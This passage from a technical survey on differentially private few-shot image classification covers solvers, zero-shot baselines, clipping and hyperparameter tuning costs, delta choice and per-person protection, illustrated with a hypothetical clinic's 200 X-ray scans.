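Gradient training is the better choice on CIFAR-100 above these numbers, but it is unclear which method is better below them. Using several public images per class raises the accuracy limit slightly, to about 77% with ten or twenty, but the selection then uses twice as much of the privacy budget. Noisy means have a higher limit than public prototypes, so gradient training should overtake them later, if at all.

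### Earlier solvers for a linear head

The least-squares solver in these comparisons comes from the 2022 work of Mehta and colleagues on large datasets. It computes the weights for class j directly:

θⱼ = (Aⱼ + αG + λI)⁻¹ · bⱼ.

The vector bⱼ is the sum of the class's feature vectors, the same quantity that a noisy class mean uses. The matrix Aⱼ describes how features vary together within the class, G describes how they vary together over all images, and I is the identity matrix. The constant α controls how strongly the solution pushes down scores for wrong classes, and λ controls how small it keeps the weights. The solver adds noise once to each of the three statistics, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of classes.

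This works well at small budgets because the solver needs only one release. DP-SGD has to divide the same budget among many steps, which rarely helps when the noise is heavy. Newton's method also uses curvature information, but it needs a new noisy matrix for every class at every step, so it does better at large budgets than at small ones. Mehta and colleagues combined the two approaches by computing one noisy feature matrix and reusing it at every step. The combined method reached 84.3% on ImageNet at epsilon = 0.1 and 88.0% at epsilon = 8.

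The reported 77.2% accuracy for the least-squares solver on CIFAR-100 at epsilon = 0.01 is hard to reconcile with the noise it requires. At a delta of 0.00001, hiding one image in a class sum takes noise with a standard deviation of about 244 in every direction, while the sum of 500 feature vectors has a length of at most 500. Even if the classes were perfectly separated and the whole privacy budget went to the sums, the correct class would score higher than the other 99 only about a third of the time. Someone should reproduce this result before anyone relies on it.

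The feature matrices are of little use to the clinic. With 768 features and epsilon = 1 split equally among the three statistics, the noise can change the matrix G by about 360 in some directions. For 200 scans, the true values of G sum to only 200 across all 768 directions. The clinic would need a very large λ to limit the effect of the noise, and the solution would then be almost the same as a noisy class sum.

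### Zero-shot classification as the baseline

CLIP and similar models learn from captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar feature vectors. Zero-shot classification uses these vectors to classify images without any training examples. A developer writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and assigns each image to the class whose description has the closest vector. This method uses no private data, so its epsilon is zero.

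Mokhtari and colleagues recommend reporting zero-shot results next to private ones, because a private result can look like a record even when a zero-shot model already beats it. They give a zero-shot accuracy of 99.75% on CIFAR-10 for ViT-G/14, but that figure is almost certainly an AUC. Their tables list pairs of numbers for trained CLIP classifiers on CIFAR-10, such as 99.75 (94.57), which make sense only as an AUC followed by an accuracy.

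*Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports zero-shot accuracies of 88.3% on CIFAR-10 and 24.9% on SVHN for an older CLIP model. The next table shows how many private examples per class FiLM needs to match these accuracies. The counts are interpolated from the 2023 few-shot results on ViT-B.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | Epsilon = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
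| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 92 | 45 | 38 | 24 |
| SVHN | 24.9% | 225 | 112 | 72 | 52 |

On CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 1, zero-shot CLIP is more accurate than private fine-tuning when there are fewer than about 90 images per class. On SVHN, private FiLM needs even more examples to match the zero-shot model, even though that model performs very poorly there.

Zero-shot models do much worse on medical images. Mokhtari and colleagues found that ViT-G/14 has a zero-shot AUC of 59.1% on CheXpert's chest X-rays and 50.7% on EyePACS's retinal photographs; random guessing would give 50%. Training a small network on the same model's features at epsilon = 1 raises the AUCs to 80.6% and 65.5%, so private data are worth using there, although neither dataset is few-shot. The zero-shot models were also general-purpose, and a model trained on X-rays and their written reports might set a much higher baseline for medical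 images.

### Private adaptation of image-text models

When CLIP is fine-tuned on private image-text pairs with DP-SGD, clipping each pair's gradient separately doesn't limit that pair's influence, because CLIP's training compares each image with every caption in the batch. Batch normalization causes the same problem. Huang and colleagues clip the gradient of the whole batch instead. At epsilon = 0.25, fine-tuning this way raised accuracy from 88.3% zero-shot to 93.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 24.9% to 87.2% on SVHN. Both training sets have thousands of images per class, so these are not few-shot results.

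Clipping the whole batch's gradient also limits the total signal, however many pairs the batch contains. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) splits each batch into groups of about 16 pairs, makes comparisons only within a group, and clips each group's gradient. Each pair can then affect only one group's gradient, and the signals from all the groups add up.

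They tested this on matching images with their captions, including ROCO, a collection of radiology images. The score is the share of images whose correct caption is among the model's ten best matches. CLIP scored 20.5% on ROCO without any private training. At epsilon = 1, whole-batch clipping lowered the score to 18.4% even with tens of thousands of training pairs, while the group method raised it to 23.2%. Comparing only the two private methods would not show that whole-batch clipping had made the model worse.

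*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) is the closest work for small datasets. It adapts vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without changing any weights. The method shows the model 100 separate small sets of private examples and records its internal activations for each. It clips and averages these activations and adds noise once. When the model answers a new question, the noisy average replaces the activations in selected parts of the network. The model can then answer any number of questions without using more of the privacy budget.

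On VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their photographs, adaptation with 900 private examples at epsilon = 1 raised accuracy from 35% to 50%, compared with 55% without privacy. On a radiology dataset, the same kind of adaptation added only 1.7 points even without privacy, so there was little accuracy gain for a private version to preserve.

The classification results look better than they are because each test has only two possible classes, so guessing is right half the time. On Flowers102, the private method scored 96.2% and its non-private version 76.8%, a gap Ngong and colleagues attribute to a weak non-private baseline. The privacy proof also seems to understate the noise required. The method limits the length of each set's contribution to the average, but changing an example can reverse the contribution's direction, which is a change of twice that length.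 The true epsilon would then be roughly double the stated one.

### A few public examples

Public examples with the right labels are far more useful than private ones because a model can learn from them without noise. On the CIFAR datasets, FiLM is about as accurate with 100 private images per class at epsilon = 1 as with four or five non-private ones, so a developer who could find five suitable public images per class would get a similar result with no private data. AdaMix, an early method from 2022, trains on a few labelled public examples first and then fine-tunes on the private ones.

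Private data help more when the privacy budget is larger. Suppose the clinic finds five public X-rays of each condition that match its own scans, and combines their class means with private means from its 40 scans, giving more weight to the more reliable mean. If the spread within each class is 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, adding the private scans reduces the error in a class score by about a tenth at epsilon = 1 and by more than half at epsilon = 8.

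The public images have to show the same conditions as the private scans, in similar patients and on similar equipment. If they differ consistently from the private scans, collecting more of them won't remove the resulting error, and the private scans become more valuable because they can correct it. The clinic can check for such differences without using its own data by training on public X-rays from one hospital and testing on those from another.

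## Clipping, batch size and the cost of tuning

A private model's accuracy depends on epsilon and on the clipping bound, batch size, number of steps and learning rate that the developer chooses. Poor choices can lower accuracy as much as a much smaller privacy budget would. In *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and reached 44% accuracy with randomly drawn settings, compared with 68% for the best settings from a grid search at the same budget.

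The few-shot accuracy curves therefore show results after tuning, with 20 trials for every cell. A clinic that cannot tune as well should expect lower accuracy at the same epsilon. The settings may also affect privacy. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that language models with the same formal guarantee can leak different amounts of information in practice, depending on how they were tuned.

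### The clipping bound

If the clipping bound R exceeds the length of every gradient, lowering it to the length of the longest one reduces the noise, which is proportional to R, without clipping any gradients. If R is below the length of every gradient, clipping shortens them all to length R. Lowering R further then shrinks signal and noise equally, and a higher learning rate compensates. The choice of R matters between these extremes, where clipping shortens some gradients but not others and so biases their average.

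Suppose a batch has 36 easy scans with gradients of length 0.5 and four hard scans with gradients of length 5. With a clipping bound of R = 5, the hard scans supply 20 of the 38 units of total gradient length. With R = 0.5, they supply only 2 of 20, but the noise is also ten times smaller. Relative to the noise, the hard scans' signal is the same in both cases, but the easy scans' signal is ten times stronger with R = 0.5. A larger bound therefore gives hard images more influence on the direction of each step, but loses some of what the model could learn from easy ones.

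Rehn and colleagues studied this trade-off by training FiLM parameters in ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base on SUN397, the full CIFAR-100, a tenth of CIFAR-100 (50 images per class) and Cassava, which has about 6,000 plant photographs in five disease classes. The clipping bounds in their grid ranged from 0.00001 to 42, depending on the dataset.

In the experiments, stronger privacy often called for a larger clipping bound R, although earlier theory suggested a smaller one because noise grows with R. On SUN397, ViT-Tiny did best with a larger bound when the privacy budget was small, and at a fixed budget the weaker backbone worked best with a larger bound than the stronger one.

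To explain this, Rehn and colleagues derived the bound that minimizes the expected squared error of the noisy, clipped gradient sum for one batch. The best bound R* is either exactly the length of one of the gradients or

R* = (U · G) / (‖U‖² + σ²d).

Here G is the sum of all gradients longer than R*, U is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1, and d is the number of trained parameters. They also proved that a smaller squared error gives a better guarantee on how much one step reduces the loss.

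The noise multiplier σ appears only in the denominator, so more noise would still require a smaller bound if the gradients stayed the same. But a model trained with more noise learns less, so more images remain hard for it and their gradients stay large, which raises G. Rehn and colleagues measured this shift on SUN397. The theorem is compatible with their finding but doesn't predict it, because it doesn't determine which of the two effects is larger.

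The formula is even less useful for a tiny dataset. For 100 full-dataset steps at epsilon = 1 and a delta of 0.005, the clinic needs a σ of about 21, so with Head's 3,845 parameters σ²d is about 1.7 million. With 200 scans, ‖U‖² is at most 40,000. The formula would then set the bound below 3% of the longest gradient's length, mainly because squared error penalizes any shrinking of the gradient, even if the learning rate can reverse it.

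Automatic clipping removes the need to choose the clipping bound R by scaling every gradient to roughly the same length, which is equivalent to using a very small bound. It lost a modest amount of accuracy compared with a tuned bound, as the table shows.

| Dataset | Epsilon = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Cassava | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

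*Percentage points lost by automatic clipping, ViT-Tiny with FiLM, calculated from the results of Rehn and colleagues. Accuracy is averaged over classes, and both methods had tuned learning rates and batch sizes.*

A small clipping bound lowers accuracy mostly on hard classes, so overall accuracy can understate the harm to accuracy on a rare or difficult condition. The results also cast doubt on the advice in *How to DP-fy ML* to find the smallest bound that slightly hurts non-private training and use it for private training. This shortcut works only if adding noise leaves the gradient lengths about the same.

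Training all parameters produces gradients with much larger norms because they have many more entries. Rehn and colleagues found that very large clipping bounds, around 40 or more, worked best on SUN397 in both easy and hard settings. Tobaben and colleagues searched only up to 10, which could be another reason why All did so badly in their study.

### Batch size and the number of steps

Many researchers fix the clipping bound at 1 and use very large batches. De and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with batch size over a broad range, as long as they had enough compute for the extra passes through the data. Rehn and colleagues found that moderate batches could beat large ones, especially at small budgets.

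The two results assume different limits on computation. If the number of steps is fixed, a larger batch makes the average gradient more reliable because each step uses more images, but training takes more computation. Rehn and colleagues instead fixed the number of passes through the data (epochs), often at eight. Doubling the batch size then halves the number of steps, and with too few steps the model's parameters stay close to their starting values.

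At small privacy budgets, smaller batches don't add much more noise in total. In a fixed number of epochs, each image contributes about the same number of gradients whatever the batch size. The noise added over T steps has a standard deviation of σR√T. By Abadi and colleagues' rule, σ is proportional to q√T/ε, where q is the sampling rate, so σ√T is proportional to qT/ε. Since qT is the number of epochs, the total noise doesn't depend on batch size. At larger budgets, the rule stops holding at a larger batch size, and batches smaller than that add more noise.

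Rehn and colleagues therefore suggest using the smallest batch that keeps σ√T close to its minimum, while making sure training has enough steps. On CIFAR-100, training needed about 20 steps.

The advice to fix the clipping bound at 1 also comes mostly from easier settings, with strong backbones or large privacy budgets. Rehn and colleagues found that small bounds work well in such settings, but they disagree with using the same value everywhere.

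The advice to use large batches suits the clinic better, because its dataset is so small that computation hardly limits it. A hundred steps on all 200 scans process 20,000 images, less than half of one pass through CIFAR-100. The clinic can use every scan at every step, which gives the least noise for a given number of steps. Doing so also avoids the mismatch between shuffled batches and an accountant that assumes Poisson sampling. The smallest batch in Rehn and colleagues' grid, 256 images, is larger than the clinic's whole dataset.

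### The learning rate

The learning rate η and the number of steps T partly substitute for each other. With full-dataset steps and a fixed budget, the total noise and the signal from a steady gradient both grow in proportion to T, so their effects on the final parameters are both proportional to η × T. Panda and colleagues therefore tune the product η × T instead of tuning each setting separately. Its best value tends to increase with the budget. They keep the clipping bound at 1 and use the full dataset as the batch.

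If the batch size changes, the learning rate usually has to change too. A common rule for DP-SGD multiplies both by the same factor. The rule assumes that the required noise multiplier changes with the square root of the sampling rate. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) found that this assumption, and therefore the rule, fails when the sampling rate is below 1/256. The clinic's sampling rate can't be that low, because even a batch of one scan gives a rate of 1/200. For DP-Adam, Rehn and colleagues found that the best learning rate often grew with the square root of the batch size instead.

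### What tuning can reveal

Choosing settings by their accuracy on private data uses that data again. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show that this can leak information, using a simple linear classifier trained on 40 points. Adding eight outliers changed which value of one setting gave the highest accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data, even if the final training run was private. The example is artificial and involves eight points rather than one, but its dataset is about as small as those in few-shot learning.

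Tobaben and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from their 20 tuning trials. A simple way to include it is to treat all 21 runs, including the final one, as equally private releases. If each run has a Gaussian privacy parameter of μ, the total is √21 × μ, or about 4.6μ. With the clinic's delta of 0.005, a single run at epsilon = 1 has a μ of 0.48. The total for 21 runs is 2.2, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.3.

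To keep the total at epsilon = 1, every run would need 4.6 times as much noise, which should lower accuracy about as much as reducing the number of shots from 50 to 11. On CIFAR-10, FiLM's accuracy at epsilon = 1 is 82% with 50 shots and 24% with 10, so the accuracy curves could be much lower than the published ones if the privacy budget included tuning.

The true leak is probably much smaller, because this calculation assumes that an attacker sees all 21 models. A developer normally releases only the last one, and a few chosen settings can't carry much information about any one image. But this intuition doesn't guarantee a smaller leak. The calculation also leaves out the 30% of images used to score the trials, which affect the choice of settings without any added noise.

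### Randomizing the number of runs

Papernot and Steinke proved that releasing only the best of many private runs can use much less privacy budget than releasing all of them. Their method draws the number of runs K at random, picks random settings for each run, and releases only the best model with its settings.

The number of runs, K, has to be random because the worst-case epsilon for a pure guarantee (delta = 0) grows in proportion to K when K is fixed. Liu and Talwar showed that if K follows a geometric distribution, the total epsilon is at most three times that of one run. Papernot and Steinke reduced this factor to two with a logarithmic distribution, which makes small values of K more likely.

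For Gaussian noise, the cost also depends on the average number of runs. Applying their bounds to the clinic gives the following totals.

| Number of runs | Total epsilon |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| Exactly 20 | 7.1 |
| 20 on average, Poisson distribution | 4.2 |
| 10 on average, Poisson distribution | 2.9 |
| 20 on average, logarithmic distribution | 3.0 |

*Calculated for full-dataset training, with epsilon = 1 for each run and a delta of 0.005.*

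The logarithmic distribution seems to offer the best trade-off, but with it, tuning has a 22% chance of stopping after a single run. With a Poisson distribution, the number of runs stays closer to its average. In Papernot and Steinke's experiment with handwritten digits, where they tuned only the learning rate, the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for the total privacy budget. *How to DP-fy ML* also favors it, but warns that private tuning is "in its infancy".

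The method can work with a few hundred images. The accuracy scores need noise too, but if the clinic sets aside 60 scans only for scoring, those scans can have their own full privacy budget. At epsilon = 1, the noise in each score would be about 3.5 percentage points, less than the error of about 5 points from testing on only 60 scans. The main drawbacks are that the final epsilon would be about three times as large and the clinic would have 60 fewer scans for training. The proof also requires settings drawn independently at random, so it wouldn't cover the adaptive search that Tobaben and colleagues used.

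### Tuning on a subset

Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, reduce the privacy loss from tuning by using a random subset of the data that includes each example with probability q. They run Papernot and Steinke's method on that subset, adapt the chosen settings to the larger dataset, and train the final model on either the remaining examples or the full dataset. Since most examples are never in the subset, the search reveals less about each one.

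When moving to the larger dataset, they keep the clipping bound, noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps the same. With DP-SGD they multiply the learning rate by the ratio of the two dataset sizes, which keeps the total noise in the parameters constant. With Adam, leaving the learning rate unchanged worked better.

This is a poor fit for the clinic. With q = 0.1, the tuning set would have about 20 scans, or four per condition. In the few-shot experiments, CIFAR-10 accuracy was close to random guessing even with five images per class at epsilon = 1. Good and bad settings would score almost the same, so the clinic would choose between them mostly by chance.

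### Extrapolating from cheap runs

Panda and colleagues tune on all the data but use very small privacy budgets for the trials. They find good values of η × T at two small budgets, fit a straight line through them, and use the line to choose the value for the final run. The stated total budget covers both the trials and the final run. They compared their method with the two earlier ones by training a linear classifier on the features of a small network pretrained on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 70.5% accuracy, while Koskela and Kulkarni's reached 67% and Papernot and Steinke's reached 66%.

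In the training from scratch described earlier, the method reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 44% for random settings and 68% for a grid search whose privacy loss was not counted. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the total budget is too small for the difficulty of the dataset, because trials with tiny budgets then provide no information.

At a total epsilon of 1, the clinic would have this problem. In a trial at epsilon = 0.1 with 40 scans per condition, epsilon times shots is only 4, which would leave accuracy close to guessing. The approach is more promising at a total of 8, because the clinic could run four trials at epsilon = 1 and its final run would need only about 10% more noise than without them. Whether the trials would be informative depends on how well the backbone's features suit X-rays.

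### Transferring settings from a smaller model

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) presents a way to tune the learning rate on a narrow network and transfer it to a wider one of the same type. Non-private training already has such methods, but they fail when privacy noise is added. The gradient of a layer's weight matrix is concentrated in a few directions, while the noise spreads over all of them and grows with the layer's width. The gradient therefore makes up a smaller part of each update in a wider network.

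They add enough extra noise to the small network to match the large network's ratio of noise to signal in each layer. For a hidden layer with n inputs and n outputs, that ratio is proportional to σ√n/B, where B is the batch size. At the same batch size, a network one-sixteenth as wide therefore needs four times the noise multiplier, so each trial leaks only a quarter as much, measured by μ. Twenty such trials and a final run would have a total μ 1.5 times that of the final run alone, instead of 4.6 times.

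The transfer step uses no private data, but the search on the small network does unless it uses public images. Wang, Bu and Zhang tested their rules on simple networks, vision transformers and the language model GPT-2, and matched or exceeded the results of tuning each model separately. The main obstacle for the clinic is that it trains only a small part of a pretrained network, and a narrower pretrained network would have different features. Rehn and colleagues found that ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base work best with different clipping bounds, which is a reason for caution, although Wang, Bu and Zhang avoid tuning the bound by using automatic clipping.

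### What the clinic could do instead

*Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (Liu and Bu, 2025) removes most of the hyperparameter search by combining automatic clipping with a learning rate that adjusts during training, using a noisy measurement of the loss. The loss is a single number, so measuring it privately uses far less of the privacy budget than training another model. This could suit a small dataset, although automatic clipping loses the most accuracy on hard tasks at small budgets.

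Tuning on public data uses none of the privacy budget. The clinic could tune on 40 public X-rays per condition at its intended epsilon and delta, then train once on its own scans. Rehn and colleagues' results suggest that the tuning runs must match the final run in backbone, privacy budget, amount of data and task difficulty, so settings from CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 8 would be a poor substitute.

When the privacy budget is small, even imperfect settings tuned on public data are probably better than a search on the private data that uses up part of the budget. Automatic clipping never lost more than 3.3 points of accuracy against a tuned clipping bound. FiLM with 50 shots on CIFAR-100 loses about 16 points when epsilon is halved from 2 to 1, and ten trials on the private data would use more than half the budget. A badly wrong learning rate could reduce accuracy much more than a wrong clipping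 bound, so most of the tuning on public data should go to the learning rate.

### How well reported gains hold up

Uncharged tuning also makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better or just better tuned. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments behind 11 methods that claimed record accuracy on images. They obtained results consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings. When they changed the dataset, the network or the budget, only seven methods fully delivered the improvements they had promised. (One of the seven is Bao's own.)

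Some accuracy gains shrink as privacy gets stronger. The techniques of De and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.1 points at epsilon = 8, 3.3 points at epsilon = 1 and only 0.2 points at epsilon = 0.1. These models were trained from scratch on 50,000 images, but gains may shrink similarly in few-shot training, where the noise is also large compared with the signal.

Automatic clipping, a newer method, and ordinary clipping differed by less than 0.1 points on two simple datasets. This fits Rehn and colleagues' finding that the choice of clipping method matters mainly on harder tasks.

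Studies disagree about which layers to train. In *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022), Cattan and colleagues recommended training the first and last layers together. Bao and Bindschaedler tried this with a vision transformer on six datasets and found it no better than training the last layer alone. In their tests, training only the last layer reached 80.7% accuracy on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, compared with 30.6% for training the whole network. But each option had only five passes through the data, so the gap may be due as much to the number of steps as to the choice of layers.

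Random variation between runs can also make a method look better when it isn't. Bao and Bindschaedler fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds. At epsilon = 0.5, accuracy ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%, a spread almost eight times as wide as without privacy. They then simulated a researcher who runs a method ten times, reports the best three results and compares them with three ordinary runs of the same method. The false positive rate was 40% for a common test that checks whether the means differ by more than the combined standard deviations, and 19% for a paired t-test.

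Few-shot results vary more from run to run, so they need more repetitions. The same study gives a rule of thumb that reliably detecting a difference takes about 16/d² pairs of runs, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 points, confirming a gain of 1 point would take about 64 pairs, but most papers report three runs or fewer.

According to Bao and Bindschaedler, only three of the 11 papers account for the privacy loss from tuning. One of the three is by De and colleagues, but Panda and colleagues list them among the researchers who left it out. Choosing between random seeds should be counted as tuning too. If the clinic trains five private models with different seeds and keeps the most accurate, it has run a five-trial search on its patients' scans. If it publishes the seed, anyone can reconstruct the noise and subtract it.

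## What a reported epsilon guarantees when the dataset is small

Two models with an epsilon of 1 can protect their training data to very different degrees. The guarantee also depends on delta, and it covers only what the training procedure counts as one example. Delta and the definition of an example matter more for small datasets, because the usual choice of delta grows as the dataset shrinks and one patient's scans can make up a large share of the data.

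### What a large delta permits

Tobaben and colleagues set delta to 1/N, so one-shot CIFAR-10, which has ten images, gets a delta of 0.1. A procedure that trains nothing and publishes each private image with probability delta would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero, because adding or removing an image makes a difference only if the procedure publishes that image. Here it would publish one image per run on average, and 65% of runs would publish at least one.

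More data doesn't reduce this risk as long as delta stays at 1/N. With the clinic's 200 scans and a delta of 0.005, the procedure exposes at least one patient 63% of the time. Near and colleagues describe another procedure that always publishes one randomly chosen person's record, which the definition allows once delta exceeds 1/N. *Differential Privacy* (2022) therefore recommends a delta far below 1/N. At a delta of 0.00001, the first procedure has a 0.2% chance of publishing any of the clinic's scans.

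*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that most practical mechanisms with a delta, including DP-SGD, can't reveal a record outright. With Gaussian noise, any model that training could produce with a given scan could also have come from training without it, so an attacker can become very confident but never certain. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls this failing gracefully. A delta of 0.1 therefore means that the stated epsilon describes a one-shot model's privacy under a very lenient standard, not that the model has a 10% chance of publishing an image.

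Other steps in a private pipeline can expose a patient's data outright. If the clinic privately filtered its own data to make its list of conditions, a condition that only one patient has could still get onto the list and expose that patient, with probability up to delta. Using one of the clinic's own scans as a class prototype, instead of a public image, would be worse because it would publish a scan every time.

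### The same models at a fixed delta

One training run satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta, so Tobaben and colleagues could convert all their few-shot budgets to a common delta of 0.00001.

| Dataset and stated epsilon | S = 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 3.3 | 1.9–2.2 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.4–1.5 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 15.8 | 12.2–13.4 | 10.7–11.6 | 10.3–10.8 | 9.3–9.5 |
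| CIFAR-100, 1 | 1.9–2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

*Epsilon at a delta of 0.00001, from Tobaben and colleagues. The ranges arise because the conversion depends on each run's noise, sampling rate and number of steps.*

The published CIFAR-10 curve for epsilon = 1 connects models whose guarantees range from an epsilon of 3.3 for the smallest datasets to 1.2 for the largest. It understates how much accuracy is lost to privacy on small datasets, because those models were trained with less noise than a fair comparison would require.

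Treating each run as a Gaussian mechanism gives a rough estimate of the error. On that basis, μ is about 0.73 for the one-shot models and about 0.30 for the 500-shot models. Matching the 500-shot guarantee would take about 2.4 times as much noise with one shot, 1.5 times with ten and 1.3 times with 25. If extra noise lowers accuracy as much as a proportional cut in shots, FiLM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall from 24% to about 18% with ten shots, from 58% to about 43% with 25, and from 82% to about 73% with 50. One-shot accuracy would not fall, because it is already at chance. These rough figures suggest that the error is largest where the accuracy curve is steepest, a range that would include the clinic's 40 scans per condition.

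The difference between the stated and recomputed epsilons affects the shot multipliers less. At epsilon = 1, private training usually needs a hundred or more examples per class to match a non-private few-shot model, and the two epsilons are closer together with that many examples.

Differences in delta also slightly affect comparisons between datasets. At the same number of shots, CIFAR-10 has a tenth as many images as CIFAR-100 and so ten times the delta. With ten shots, a stated epsilon of 1 becomes about 2 on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, so part of CIFAR-10's higher private accuracy comes from weaker privacy.

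The choice of accountant matters much less at a fixed delta. Tobaben and colleagues repeated the conversion with the PRV accountant, which is more accurate than their Rényi accountant. For CIFAR-10 at a stated epsilon of 1, the converted epsilon fell from 3.3 to about 3.1 with one shot and from 1.2 to 1.1 with 500 shots. Most of the recomputed values fell by 6% to 8%.

The Rényi accountant gives a looser bound on epsilon when delta is very large. For the one-shot models at a delta of 0.1, the Gaussian calculation gives an epsilon of about 0.65, compared with 1 from the Rényi accountant. A researcher who used an exact accountant and kept delta at 1/N would have added less noise for the same epsilon, and accuracy at the left end of the curve would have looked even better.

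### Choosing delta for 200 scans

If the clinic trains a model for 100 steps on its full dataset with a noise multiplier of 21, it could truthfully report that same model's epsilon as 1.0 at a delta of 0.005, 1.3 at 0.001 or 1.9 at 0.00001.

Mokhtari and colleagues propose setting delta in benchmark results to the largest power of ten no greater than 1/N. This works well for their medical datasets, giving 0.00001 for the 35,126 training images of EyePACS. For the clinic it gives 0.001, at which the procedure that publishes scans at random would still expose someone in 18% of runs. For ten images it gives 0.1 again. Near and colleagues, in the December 2023 draft of their NIST guidelines, consider a delta of 0.00001 reasonable in most cases when converting from another form of the guarantee. That fixed value is a better choice for a small dataset.

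A fixed delta also avoids a small leak of the dataset's exact size, which is private when neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed scan. If the clinic announces a delta of exactly 1/200, an attacker who already knows of 199 scans learns that there is one more.

Gomez and colleagues would avoid choosing a delta by reporting μ, which doesn't need one. In their example, a Gaussian mechanism with epsilon = 8 at a delta of 0.000000001 is more private than one with epsilon = 6 at a delta of 0.00001, despite its higher epsilon, because its μ is 1.26 rather than 1.31. For DP-SGD with sampled batches, μ is only a summary of the full guarantee. It is a close one if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps, but few-shot runs are often shorter. If every step uses the full dataset, μ is exact for any number of steps. The clinic can train this way, and its μ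 would be 0.48.

μ is a poor summary for methods with a pure guarantee, where delta is zero. Gomez and colleagues' conversion turns a pure epsilon of 1 into a μ of 1.23, which would make public prototypes at epsilon = 1 look less private than a Gaussian method at epsilon = 4 and a delta of 0.00001, with a μ of 0.92. For prototypes, the pure epsilon is the better number to report.

### One image or one person

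The clinic's patients care whether an attacker can tell that they were treated there. If a patient contributed five scans, the attacker has to distinguish a dataset with all five from one with none. A guarantee for single scans doesn't cover that comparison directly, but applying it five times gives a weaker one. Let P₅ be the probability of some outcome when all five scans are present, P₄ the probability with four, and so on. Then P₅ ≤ e^ε · P₄ + δ, P₄ ≤ e^ε · P₃ + δ, and so on down to P₀. Substituting each inequality into the one before gives

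P₅ ≤ e^(5ε) · P₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + e^(3ε) + e^(4ε)).

When the reported epsilon is 1, the patient's epsilon is 5 and delta grows by a factor of 86. A delta of 0.00001 becomes 0.00086, which is tolerable, but the clinic's delta of 0.005 becomes 0.43, which is almost no guarantee.

For DP-SGD, this overstates delta. Removing five scans changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most 5R instead of R, so the patient's μ is five times 0.48, or 2.4. This gives an epsilon of about 8.3 at the original delta of 0.005, and about 12.4 at a delta of 0.00001. The patient's epsilon is therefore five times the original only if delta is allowed to grow as well, and at the same delta it is more than five times the original.

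The clinic would need five times as much noise to give this patient the protection that one scan has now. That should reduce accuracy about as much as cutting its data from 40 scans per condition to eight. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 1, the same cut turns a fairly good classifier into a nearly useless one.

Limiting how many scans each patient contributes usually reduces accuracy less. Near and colleagues describe keeping only the first k records from each person, or a random k, and scaling the noise to k. Suppose 100 of the clinic's patients have one scan each and another 20 have five. If the clinic keeps everything, it has 200 scans but needs five times the noise. If it keeps one scan per patient, it has 120 scans and needs no extra noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is three times as high. If all the patients had five scans, the two options would have the same signal-to-noise ratio, and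 keeping everything would be slightly better because five scans show more variation than one.

Near and colleagues recommend protecting the whole person by default, and consider the unit of protection more important than epsilon in many ways. They suggest writing down the two situations an attacker should not be able to tell apart, then checking whether the corresponding datasets count as neighbours.

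### Protecting whole users in federated training

In federated learning, many people's devices train a shared model without sending their images to a central server. In each round, the server sends the current model to a sample of users. Each user's device trains it on that user's images and returns the change in its parameters. The system clips each user's entire change to a maximum length and adds noise to the sum of the changes, so the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's images together.

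The number of users now replaces N. A user with 100 images can send a more reliable update than a user with one, but clipping limits both updates to the same maximum length. Extra images per user therefore don't reduce the noise relative to the signal the way extra users do.

Tobaben and colleagues tested this on FLAIR, a dataset of about 400,000 photographs from some 50,000 users, in which one photograph can have several labels. They trained on 41,131 users at epsilon = 2, with delta set to N^−1.1, or about 0.000008. The main measure is macro average precision. It scores how well the model ranks images with a given label above those without it, then averages over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The overall score pools all the labels, so common ones dominate it.

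| Backbone | Trainable layers | Macro, ε = 2 | Macro, ε = ∞ | Overall, ε = 2 | Overall, ε = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Head | 47.2 | 57.9 | 83.4 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-18 | FiLM | 51.9 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| ResNet-18 | All | 44.3 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Head | 50.4 | 60.5 | 83.8 | 86.7 |
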